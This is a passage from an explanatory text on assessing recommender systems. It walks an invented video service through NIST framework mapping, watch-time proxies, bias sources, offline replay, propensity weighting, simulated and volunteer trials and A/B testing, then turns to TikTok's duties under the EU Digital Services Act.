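|---|---|---|
| People learning a skill | To find the right lesson quickly and leave | A longer visit is a better visit |
| People unwinding in the evening | Something pleasant, and then bed | They will stop when they have had enough |
| Households that share an account | Something for whoever is watching | One account is one person |
| Uploaders | A fair chance of finding an audience | Good videos hold people for longer |

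The third column is the most useful because the team could check each entry. NIST recommends interviewing users about their expectations, which need not be expensive. Spotify's researchers began their list of eight intents with only 12 interviews.

The team also has to consider whether it needs an AI system at all. It could list new videos from the channels a person follows, or have editors choose videos. The team notes that new users follow nobody and that editors could not keep up with the uploads. But someone looking for a particular chord might do better with a good index of lessons than with any ranking, so the team proposes to build that index as well.

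Map 1 also covers the company's own motives. NIST advises teams to flag "latent incentives" that may contribute to harm, and to compare the system's business purpose with the organisation's stated values. The entry for this recommender reads, "We sell adverts by the minute, so we would earn more from a ranking that wasted people's time." Recording the incentive doesn't remove it, but it gives the team a reason not to treat revenue as proof that the new ranking works.

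### What watch time stands for

Map 2 covers the system rather than its setting. Under Map 2.1 the team defines the system's task, and NIST names recommenders as one of its examples, alongside classifiers and generative models. A narrow definition makes the risks easier to see, so the team writes "Order up to 300 candidate videos on the home page for signed-in adults, by expected minutes watched" rather than "Show people videos they will love", which could cover almost anything. This leaves out the autoplay queue and children's profiles, so the team would need to revisit the map before using the score there. The same would apply before the finance department used the score to decide which uploaders to pay, which NIST would call an "off-label" use.

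Map 2.3 covers test design, data selection and construct validation. A construct is something people want to measure but can't observe directly, such as "hireability", which is NIST's example. A proxy target is the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. Construct validation means checking whether the proxy target tracks the construct. NIST advises teams to document "constructs and proxy targets".

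For the video service, the construct is whether a viewer found something worth their time, and the proxy target is minutes watched. One flaw is that ranking by this target favours long videos, which the team can work out with simple arithmetic before training a model. A three-minute guitar lesson can never score above 3, even if the viewer is certain to click on it and watch to the end. A forty-minute video gets the same score if the viewer has a 7.5% chance of clicking on it and watching it through.

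Other failures depend on how people watch.

| What happens | Minutes recorded | What the viewer got |
|---|---|---|
| She finds the chord in 40 seconds and leaves | Under 1 | Everything she wanted |
| He sits through ten minutes of chat before the recipe | 12 | A recipe he could have had in two minutes |
| She falls asleep while a documentary plays | 50 | Very little |
| He watches quarrel clips long after losing interest | 40 | A late night |
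| She stops because her mobile data is running out | 2 | Less than she wanted |

Minutes watched would be a more reliable proxy for an evening documentary than for a lesson, so the team marks lessons and recipes as the videos for which it is least reliable. The team considers ranking by the proportion of a video that people watch instead, but that would favour twenty-second clips and, like any new proxy, would need its own table.

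The team then lists what it doesn't know. It has logs from December and January, when schools were closed. The logs come from a home page ordered by clicks, so they contain little about videos that the old system ranked low. They don't show whether a viewer was asleep or paying attention, and the service has never asked anyone whether a visit was worth the time. NIST warns that teams may choose data because it is available rather than because it suits the purpose. Watch time is an example, since the service already has billions of minutes of it and no survey answers.

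### Where the skews come from

The Playbook tells teams to look for systemic, computational and human sources of bias but describes them only briefly. NIST explains them more fully in Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues. All three kinds of bias could affect the video service.

Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures that favour some groups, whether or not anyone intends it. The service lends cameras and editors to uploaders in the two cities where it has offices. Their videos look better and hold viewers for longer, so a ranking by watch time would give them still more views. This bias comes from how the service treats uploaders, so the model could reproduce it even if it predicted watch time perfectly.

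Statistical and computational bias can arise when the data doesn't represent the people the system will serve. The service trains its model only on viewers who keep their watch history switched on. People under 25 make up 30% of its viewers but 12% of those in the training data, because many of them turn their history off. The model will probably predict their viewing less accurately, and the team could reduce this skew by giving more weight to the young viewers in that data.

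Human bias consists of systematic errors in how people think. The team proposed watch time because its members love long documentaries, and they may read any rise in minutes as a sign that viewers are happier. This confirmation bias can affect which tests they run and when they stop. Reweighting the data does not correct it, but the team could ask uninvolved colleagues to write down, before testing, which results would count against the proposal.

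Schwartz and colleagues argue that organisations concentrate on statistical bias and neglect the other kinds. This is understandable, since engineers can correct a sample without anyone else's permission, but changing the camera scheme would involve another department's budget.

### Parts from other companies

Few services build everything themselves. Under Map 4, the team identifies the risks of each component, including third-party software and data, and records its risk controls for each one.

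The video service buys a classifier that labels videos by topic, and the new ranking would use the labels to predict viewing. The supplier advertises 90% accuracy. On the service's own videos, the classifier is right about 95% of those in English and 60% of those in Polish or Urdu, which make up 15% of the collection. The overall figure is 0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 60%, or just under 90%. This matches the supplier's claim, even though the classifier mislabels 40% of the Polish and Urdu videos. People who upload in those languages may lose viewers as a result, for example if their cookery lessons are shown among the news, where few people watch them for long.

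The team records the gap and a control for it, which is that the ranking will ignore topic labels for those languages until the supplier improves the labels. It also records that the supplier can update the classifier without notice, which could change the home page for reasons nobody at the service can see. NIST also includes legal risks here, such as whether a supplier had the right to use the data in its product.

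### Who gains and who loses

Under Map 5, the team estimates how likely each impact is and how large it would be, counting benefits as well as harms. NIST suggests drawing on expected use, similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team.

| Impact | Likelihood | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer misleading thumbnails | 80% | A small benefit to 2 million viewers | YouTube's reason for dropping clicks |
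| Short lessons lose places on the home page | Nearly certain | 4,000 uploaders, some of whom live on the income | The formula |
| More late-night viewing that people regret | 60% | Up to 200,000 people who watch after midnight | An experiment on a Chinese platform, which did not measure regret |
| Worse recommendations for people with little mobile data | Unknown | Unknown | None, because the logs don't record data limits |

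The size of an impact has to include how much each person is affected, and no formula can supply that. Multiplying likelihood by the number of people and sorting the list would leave it out. The thumbnails would count for 1.6 million people and the short lessons for about 4,000, although a viewer is spared an annoyance and an uploader may lose a living.

The last row would have no score, so it might drop off the list. People with small data allowances may be the worst served, but the service has collected no evidence about them. Under Measure 1.1, NIST wants organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure, which would at least keep the row in the table.

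The team can fill some gaps by asking people who know things the logs don't contain. It asks people who upload short lessons how much of their income comes from the home page. It asks a sleep researcher how to word a question about late viewing, and a group that works with low-income families how people ration their data. It also interviews former users, because those who left over a bad feed won't answer a survey inside the app. NIST wants organisations to consult such people regularly, not just once, and to have staff and procedures for incorporating their answers.

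### Grounds for not releasing

NIST expects an organisation to know enough after mapping to make an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, build or release the system. The Playbook advises setting in advance a maximum level of risk above which the organisation won't release the system. Stakeholders can contribute to the decision, but it should be independent of their financial and reputational interests. Risks that are too difficult to map can also be a reason not to proceed.

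The team writes that it will not release the new ranking if any of these is true:

- The share of viewers who say their visit was worth the time falls by more than two percentage points, even if they watch for longer.
- Videos under five minutes lose more than a quarter of their views from the home page.
- The team can't estimate how many children watch through shared accounts.
- Engineers can't restore the old ranking within a day.

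Under the video team's first condition, the ranking could fail even if watch time rose. Facebook did something close to the opposite when Mark Zuckerberg declined to launch a correction to reshares if it materially reduced the company's engagement metric. The video team chose its two-point threshold beforehand because the figure would look negotiable to people who had just seen an 8% rise in watch time.

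The condition also shows how much evidence the team needs. If about 70% of viewers now say their visit was worth it, and n people answer under each ranking, chance alone could produce a difference of up to roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

With 2,000 answers for each ranking, the margin of error is 2.8 percentage points, so the survey couldn't reliably detect the fall the team has said it won't accept. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,000 answers for each ranking. At a response rate of 4%, which is typical of such surveys, the service would have to ask around 100,000 people under each ranking. A team that can't do this should say so in the map, or choose another condition, before the tests begin.

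ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, offers more guidance on the document itself. It covers when to assess an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society, and how to record the assessment. Like NIST's framework, it is voluntary.

### What people who build recommenders do

Real teams seldom have this much time or freedom. For *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025), Yan, Wang and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommenders at large technology companies. The interviewees preferred to correct for several kinds of skew together rather than concentrate on demographic groups, and they relied more on measures they found intuitive than on those in academic papers. They struggled to reconcile fairness work with their own roles and with constraints from above, including those set by legal and compliance staff.

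An intuitive measure is easier for engineers to explain to the managers who control the release, but it can be the wrong measure. In the electricians' advert example, overall exposure was the simpler measure, and it favoured the system that treated qualified women worse.

*Scoping Fairness Objectives and Identifying Fairness Metrics for Recommender Systems* (Smith, Beattie and Cramer, 2023) starts from the observation that practitioners struggle to find a definition of fairness that suits their product because there are so many competing ones. The researchers collected measures from 24 papers, arranged them as a decision tree, and discussed it with practitioners in 15 interviews. One early choice is whom the system should be fair to. At the video service, a rule that protected uploaders of short lessons might give some viewers slightly worse recommendations, and no measure can determine whether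 that is acceptable.

A larger study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, combined 35 interviews with a survey of 267 practitioners who worked on many kinds of product. Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. Many lacked the demographic data to look for the problems themselves, just as Meta's advertising engineers lacked data on race. Some also lacked the necessary knowledge. One interviewee, who worked on a product that recognised celebrities, knew what Beyoncé looked like but could not have fixed a gap in the pictures of a Taiwanese star.

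These are accounts from people willing to be interviewed, who may care more about fairness than their colleagues do. The studies explain why a careful map is hard to produce, but they didn't compare teams with and without one, so they can't show how much mapping improves a recommender.

### How far a map can go

Organisations can choose which of NIST's outcomes to adopt. The video service could complete Map 1, skip Map 5 and still tell the public that it uses the framework. It wouldn't have to show the result to anyone outside the company, whereas European law requires the largest platforms to assess their risks and undergo audits. Privacy has some advantage, because a team may write "we would earn more from a ranking that wasted people's time" only if it doesn't expect a regulator to read it, but it also makes the admission easy for the company to ignore.

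Identifying a risk can achieve very little by itself. The Facebook employee who warned early on about favouring controversial posts had, in NIST's terms, identified an impact before the company knew its size, yet Facebook went on counting angry reactions for nearly three years. A map containing the same warning would have helped only if someone had been responsible for measuring the risk and a bad result had obliged managers to act. NIST assigns those jobs, which take more effort than mapping, to its other three functions.

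A team also can't map a risk it hasn't imagined. Few teams would have predicted that videos telling people to go to bed would increase late-night viewing for weeks. NIST is aware of the problem, and the reading list in its Playbook includes *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), by Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford. NIST mainly recommends involving people with different experience, studying past incidents and repeating the mapping as the system changes.

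These remedies work best for harms that someone can notice. An uploader whose audience vanishes will complain, but a viewer won't report a lesson she would have loved and was never shown, so incident reports and feedback have their own exposure bias. To find such harms, the team has to ask who is missing from its data and then look for those people, as it did with people who have little mobile data.

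### The revision

NIST is now rewriting the framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the name doesn't mean that the framework now covers only systems more capable than people. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

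The draft keeps the four functions. The 2025 instructions apply most directly to Map 1.2, which in version 1.0 calls for a team with demographic diversity and broad expertise. The video service could still recruit a Polish speaker to check the topic labels and list false health videos among its risks, but it might have to think of both without a prompt from the framework. The instructions did not mention fairness or bias, which have their own entry under Measure.

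Version 1.0 of the framework remains the finished text while NIST collects comments. NIST plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so the Playbook's advice on constructs and proxy targets still applies for now.

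## Testing a new ranking system before release

The invented video service has now mapped its risks and set four conditions under which it won't release the candidate, its proposed ranking by watch time. The team can run most of its tests before any viewer sees the candidate, so it starts with those that take little effort and don't expose anyone to the new ranking. The test results are also invented.

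### Replaying the logs

Offline evaluation tests a ranking system on stored data, without live users. The usual method is a replay, in which the team hides one video from each viewer's history, gives the new system the rest, and checks whether the hidden video appears in its top ten. The hit rate is the share of viewers for whom it does. A replay takes hours rather than weeks, and it catches gross faults. For example, if a bug made the system pick videos at random, the hit rate would be close to zero.

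Suppose a replay test hides a video that each viewer watched and checks whether a system recommends it. The current system gets a hit rate of 20% and the candidate gets 14%. This doesn't show that the candidate is worse, because people mostly watched videos that the current system recommended, so the hidden video is usually one of its choices. If the candidate suggests a documentary that a viewer would have loved but never saw, that counts as a miss. A near copy of the current system would score well even if it repeated the same mistakes.

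*Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2015) measured this effect using data from Viadeo, a professional social network that suggested skills for members to add to their profiles. The study tested two algorithms, each of which recommended its own fixed set of five skills to every member. One recommended the skills that Viadeo had promoted most in two campaigns, and the other recommended common skills that the campaigns had left out. Neither algorithm changed, but over the period of the campaigns the first one's replay score rose by more than 25% and the second one's fell by 33%. Members had added the skills that Viadeo suggested, and in the replay these additions counted as correct predictions by the first algorithm.

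The researchers corrected for this by reweighting the test so that skills were about as common as they had been before the campaigns. Adjusting only 20 skills kept the first algorithm's score fairly stable. The video service can't do the same because it has no record of what people watched before it began recommending videos to them.

Replays are more trustworthy for comparing similar rankers. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, trained one model for the German online shop OTTO and could adjust how much it favoured clicks over orders. They tested five settings, each on a different random group of customers, for two weeks and about 26.5 million displayed recommendations. A setting whose replay score was 1% higher got about 0.9% more clicks. But all five settings used the same model, so the result is weak evidence for what would happen if a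 company replaced a ranking by clicks with a ranking by watch time.

### Propensity weighting

The team can partly correct for the current system's choices if it knows each item's propensity, the probability that the system showed it to a given person. Propensity weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by how much more often, or less often, the candidate would have shown the item:

estimated result = (1/n) × Σ (new probability ÷ old probability) × outcome

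Here n is the number of recommendations in the log, and the outcome is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Suppose the current system showed video A 900 times and video B 100 times, and the candidate would show A 20% of the time and B 80%.

| Video | Times shown | Clicks | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 ÷ 0.9 = 0.22 | 20 |
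| B | 100 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | 240 |

The raw click rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The weighted estimate for the candidate is 260 out of 1,000, or 26%. In this simple case, the team can check the estimate directly. People clicked on A 10% of the time and on B 30% of the time, and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.

The estimate relies heavily on a few records. Each click on B counts eight times, so if six fewer people had clicked on it, the estimate would have been 21.2%.

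A worse problem arises when the current system never showed an item at all. Suppose the candidate would show A 20% of the time, B 50% and a third video, C, 30%. The log has no record of C, but 40% of viewers would click on it. The candidate's true click rate would be 2% + 15% + 12% = 29%, while the weighted estimate is only 17%. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error always has this form:

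error = −Σ (new probability × average outcome), added up over the items never shown

In the example this is 0.3 × 40%, or 12 percentage points. A longer log from the same system wouldn't reduce it, because the log would still contain no responses to C.

The error can also make a bad ranker look better than it is. If the team scores each complaint as −1 and everything else as 0, an item that nobody saw gets the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with scores between −1 and 0, in which the method could choose a system with a true average of −0.7 over one with a true average of −0.1. This can happen if 60% of the worse system's choices never appear in the log.

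The average weight can help the team spot missing evidence. In the first example, it is 1 over the 1,000 recommendations, as it should be. In the second, it is 0.7, which means the team has no evidence about 30% of what the candidate would show. The team could stop the candidate from showing those items, use a model to estimate how people would respond to them, or consider only candidates that rarely choose them. Sachdeva and colleagues found the last approach particularly effective, but here it would again favour rankers that resemble the current one. Instead, the current system could show a few videos at random from now on, which would give the next candidate a fairer test.

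Even a perfect estimate would measure only clicks. If B's thumbnail suggests a fight that never happens, people will click and be disappointed, and the weighted figure will still be 26%. The team could apply the same formula to minutes watched or survey answers, but minutes would have the faults already listed in the map, and the service has never run a survey.

### What an average hides

The topic classifier's 90% accuracy did not show its errors in Polish and Urdu. A ranker's hit rate or click rate can also stay the same while its rankings get worse for some viewers.

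*Beyond NDCG* (Chia, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021) introduced RecList, a free software package for finding such problems. It runs behavioural tests, which check how a recommender performs in particular situations, and needs only the recommender's output, not its code. The researchers tried it on three systems that suggested products to go with what was already in a shopper's cart at a sportswear shop. Two systems, one built with a published method and the other sold by Google, looked almost equal overall, with the next product among their ten suggestions 19.7% and 19.9% of the time.

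RecList showed that the published method and Google's system behaved quite differently. The published method did 40% better on rarely viewed products, and Google's did 200% better on the most popular ones. The published method was also especially good at predicting Asics products, which made up for slightly weaker results on Nike. A shop about to run a Nike campaign would want to know that. For legal and financial reasons, Chia and colleagues could not make the comparison entirely fair, so it illustrates the testing method rather than showing which system is better.

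Other tests measure how bad the mistakes are. If someone next watched *When Harry Met Sally*, then *You've Got Mail* was a reasonable suggestion and *Terminator* was a poor one, but a hit rate counts both as misses. RecList measures how far each wrong suggestion was from the right answer. It can also check simple rules, such as flagging suggestions that cost far more than the item in the cart. Someone who buys a television may need a cable, but the reverse is seldom true.

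Under the video team's own rules, the candidate should not suggest lesson seven of a course to someone who hasn't seen lesson one, or fill the page with videos in a language the viewer has never watched. The team also runs the candidate on a day of real requests without showing anyone the results, and counts the home page places given to videos under five minutes. The current system gives them 30% of places and the candidate gives them 18%, a fall of 40%. Their views may not fall as much as their places, but the team has said it won't release a ranking that cuts those views by more than a quarter. It therefore adds a separate row for short lessons, which raises their share of places to 25%, and continues with the revised candidate.

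These tests, like the map, find only the faults that someone thought to look for, although the map lists some groups to check, such as viewers under 25.

### Changing one detail

The team can also test the candidate with a profile swap, in which it copies a viewer's profile, changes one thing, and compares the two lists of recommendations. This relies on the idea of a counterfactual outcome, which Xu and colleagues explain in their survey of causal methods as what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. The "treatment" can be a characteristic such as sex. Nobody can observe both outcomes for a real person, but the team can run its ranking system on both versions of the profile.

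Suppose the team changes the sex on a profile from female to male, and seven of the ten recommended videos stay the same. The team should also run the unchanged profile twice, since many rankers include some randomness. If those two lists share nine videos, the change of sex probably accounts for about two of the three differences. The team would repeat this test with thousands of profiles and look at what the new videos were. The agents that ran accounts on X tested its live feed in a similar way.

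Finding no difference does not rule out bias, because viewing histories can act as a proxy for sex, as they may have for race at Netflix. The team could also swap parts of the history, but it would have to decide which videos count as typical of women, and it could no longer separate the effect of sex from the effect of taste.

Changing the actions in a user profile is a more direct test for misread intent. The team invents a profile of someone learning the guitar, then adds one evening on which she watched forty minutes of videos of musicians arguing. If such videos go from one of her ten recommendations to six, the new system is treating a single long session as a strong preference. In another copy of the profile, she finds the chord she needs after forty seconds and closes the video. If guitar lessons then disappear from her recommendations, the system has treated a successful visit as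 a rejection. The team can call these results mistakes because it invented the viewer's reasons. With a real profile, it could measure how much the recommendations changed but not whether the viewer would have approved.

### Simulated users

A simulated user can keep using the service, whereas a profile swap covers only one list. Older simulators follow fixed rules, such as clicking more often on videos that match an assigned taste. If the rules are realistic, a team can use these simulators to retrain a ranker many times in an afternoon and look for feedback loops.

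Newer simulators use language models. In the one developed by Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, each simulated user works roughly like this:

1. A language model infers an age, an occupation and a personality from a real person's history.
2. It writes the person a daily schedule, which determines when, where and why they open the service, along with their mood, budget and free time.
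3. The simulated user looks at a page of recommendations and decides which items are worth watching.
4. The model estimates how tired, curious or bored the user is, then chooses an action, such as clicking, scrolling, giving a rating or leaving.
5. It stores what happened in a memory and repeats the last two steps until the user leaves.

The researchers compared their simulator's predictions with the results of 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. The predictions correlated more closely with the real results than those of earlier simulators did. The researchers also used the simulator to choose settings for a live recommender. People viewed 58.9% of the recommended items with those settings, compared with 52.1% before and 53.5% with settings chosen by a standard offline score. The average satisfaction score rose from 3.82 to 4.24.

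That is encouraging, but in the 55 tests the simulator had to predict how many pages people visited. People who can't find anything to eat also visit a lot of pages, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean the recommendations were good.

Two studies from Amazon suggest more caution. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past tests of marketing designs. For each test they created 1,000 simulated users, each modelled on a real customer who had taken part. The simulated users reacted much more strongly to the changes than the real customers had. They got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, but Hut and Masoero conclude that this is not clear evidence that the simulator can predict direction. Always guessing that the new design would do better was right 57% of the time, and the simulator tended to make that prediction. The real effects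 were also so small that two runs of the same real test would have agreed on direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero had more success with the size of the effects, which they corrected in 16 tests by comparing simulated behaviour with real behaviour from before the test.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, got better results on 40 tests, predicting the right direction in 75% of those that measured clicks and 80% of those that measured subscriptions. They started with more than 90 tests but left out those with unclear results, which made the task easier. The higher figures also come from showing simulated users both designs side by side, a comparison real customers never see. When simulated users rated each design separately, they got the direction right only 40% to 45% of the time. The researchers also chose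 the best format using the same 40 tests, so it might do less well on new ones.

Both studies were about advert design rather than feed order, and newer language models may do better. But other research has found faults that matter particularly for recommenders. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so they would be a poor test of a home page that annoys people. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a setting meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changes what the user likes, which distorts the satisfaction scores. A simulator with this fault mixes up activity and preference, which the video team is trying to tell apart.

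*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is in effect an observational study. In a real experiment, random assignment makes the groups alike, but a language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out, so changing what a simulated user sees may also change the kind of person it simulates. The researchers tried to correct for this by asking the simulated users about traits such as income, education and religion, and adjusting for the differences.

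Simulations may also hide disparities between groups, according to earlier studies cited in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026). Hut and Masoero point out that a company that uses simulated users to decide which ideas deserve a real test may discard ideas that would have helped the people its simulator represents worst.

The video team therefore uses simulated users to find problems with the candidate system, not to approve it. The team instructs 1,000 simulated users to find one short lesson and leave. If many of them end up watching something else for half an hour, the result is worth investigating. Passing this test is only weak evidence of how real people will behave late at night.

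### Trials with volunteers

A new ranking can be tested on volunteers, who can say whether they are glad to have seen something and can agree to questions that would be intrusive in an ordinary app. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on volunteers' real Facebook, Reddit and X feeds to see whether they could reduce hostility between supporters of different parties. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the organisers chose the other two.

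| Ranking | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats |
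| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to the person's interests |

Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to the researchers' server, which rearranged the posts and sent them back. The server returned the control group's feeds unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower page couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the US presidential election in November, and just before the inauguration in January. The researchers listed their main outcomes in advance in a public registry entry, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

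The analysis covers 9,386 people. Across all five rankings, an index of partisan hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the rankings, Add News and the one that moved bridging posts up and toxic posts down, had a clear effect on their own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

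Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is therefore true only of X. The losses on Facebook and Reddit were small, though, and a company might well accept them.

However, people's experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, on an index of whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these rankings may have removed posts people valued. So a ranking can do some good for society and still be a worse match for what its users want. The team would have missed this if it had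 measured only hostility and time.

The fall in hostility is small, and with ten main outcomes a team should expect an occasional false positive. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, makes the result more believable. The researchers altered the X feeds of 1,256 people during a ten-day study. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder.

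Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys in the feed. While scrolling, people with the gentler feed reported 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but a survey after the trial found no clear difference in emotions. A team that asked only at the end would have missed the effect. The video team should probably ask its volunteers twice, once on the home page and again the next morning, when they may regret having stayed up.

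Volunteers are not typical users, and many drop out. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 completed the last survey. The groups dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them is still reasonably fair. The results may not apply to people who would never install the extension, or to phones, where it didn't work. A trial like this also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and people began to write different posts as a result.

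### Limited release

The team now runs an A/B test on ordinary viewers, who have not volunteered. The test's survey has to go to about 100,000 people under each ranking, so the new ranking will reach 5% of the service's two million users. About 10,000 of them will be people who watch after midnight, and some will be children using a parent's account.

Even a limited release can harm the users who receive the new ranking. The team can reduce this risk by starting with 1% of users, agreeing in advance on results that would end the test, and practising how to restore the old ranking within a day. But a smaller or shorter test can detect only larger harms, so the team can't make the risk negligible and still learn what it needs to know.

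One way to learn more from the same number of people is to ignore cases where the two rankings agree. If both would have shown a viewer the same video, her response adds noise but says nothing about which ranking is better. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, treats the whole test as one system that uses each ranking part of the time, and applies propensity weighting to its log:

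weight = (new probability − old probability) ÷ probability during the test

If half of viewers get each ranking, the test would show video A from the earlier example 55% of the time and video B 45%. The weight is −0.7 ÷ 0.55 = −1.27 for A and 0.7 ÷ 0.45 = 1.56 for B. It is zero for any video that both rankings show equally often. The estimated difference in click rate is 0.55 × 10% × (−1.27) + 0.45 × 30% × 1.56, or 14 percentage points, which is the gap between 26% and 12%. Jeunen proves that the method is never less precise than the ordinary comparison, and is more precise when the rankings overlap. He has tested it only in simulations, and it requires the service to record the probabilities.

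The two groups can also affect each other through the shared log, as they may have in the sleep campaign. If people like the documentaries the candidate recommends, the current system will learn to recommend documentaries too, and the test will understate the candidate's improvement. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias". *BAFF* (2026), a paper on online advertising, warns that it can lead a company to reject a better model or release a worse one. Keeping the logs separate removes the bias, but a candidate with 5% of users would then have very little data to learn from.

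After four weeks, watch time is 8% higher under the candidate, but 67% of its viewers say their visit was worth it, compared with 70% in the other group. The margin of error on this difference is two points, so the true fall could be anything from one point to five. The team had said it would not release the ranking if the share fell by more than two points, but it did not say whether this meant the measured fall (three points) or the smallest plausible fall (one point). It should have decided this beforehand. The cautious reading is that the candidate has failed, because the measured fall is over the limit.

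If the candidate had passed, some risks would have remained. Uploaders have little reason to pad their videos when only 5% of viewers see the new ranking, but they would have a strong reason after a full release. The team would need to keep a small group on the old ranking for some months to see how the two diverged. Even then, the team could not measure the effect of padding, because both groups would be choosing from the same padded videos.

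| Test | Faults it can detect | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Broken output, and differences between similar rankers | Poor or good choices that the old system rarely made |
| Propensity weighting | Exposure bias among items that the old system sometimes showed | Bad results for items never shown, and clicks that people regret |
| Behavioural tests | Weak results for one group or type of item, and absurd suggestions | Anything nobody thought to check |
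| Profile swaps | Different lists for otherwise identical people, and overreaction to one action | Group disparities that come from viewing histories |
| Simulated users | Feedback loops, and failure to serve an assigned intent, if the simulation is realistic | Frustration, regret and the behaviour of poorly represented groups |
| Volunteer trials | Gaps between what people watch and what they value, and changes in mood or attitude | Harm to people who don't volunteer |
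| Limited release | Lower satisfaction and group disparities among ordinary users | Slow harm, and changes in what uploaders make |

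## TikTok's risk assessments under European law

The invented video service set its own limits and could have dropped them without telling anyone. The Digital Services Act requires a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess the risks its recommender creates, reduce them, and publish an account of both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a service that doesn't comply up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

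TikTok has about 170 million users in the EU. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against it. The third concerns misread intent. The Commission objects that the For You feed treats watching a video as a sign that the user wants more like it. As of mid-November 2026, none of the findings was final.

### What the Act requires

The Commission designated TikTok a "very large online platform" on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's explainer *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). These are the duties that matter most for its recommender:

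| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language, and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
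| 38 | Offer at least one version of the recommender that doesn't use profiling |
| 42 | Publish the assessment, the measures and the audit report, leaving out confidential information |

Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) lists the four groups of systemic risk. The first three are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and harm to public debate, elections and security. The fourth includes harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how the design of its recommender affects each risk. Mapping under NIST's framework is similar but voluntary.

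Articles 27 and 38 give users limited help. A company can truthfully explain, as Article 27 requires, that its feed uses viewing time, but users may still not realise that lingering on sad videos will bring more of them. TikTok's feed without profiling, which Article 38 requires, shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Switching to it would end a run of sad videos, but the user would also lose recommendations she liked, such as guitar lessons.

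### TikTok Lite

The duty to assess a feature before launch had its first test in April 2024, when TikTok released the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

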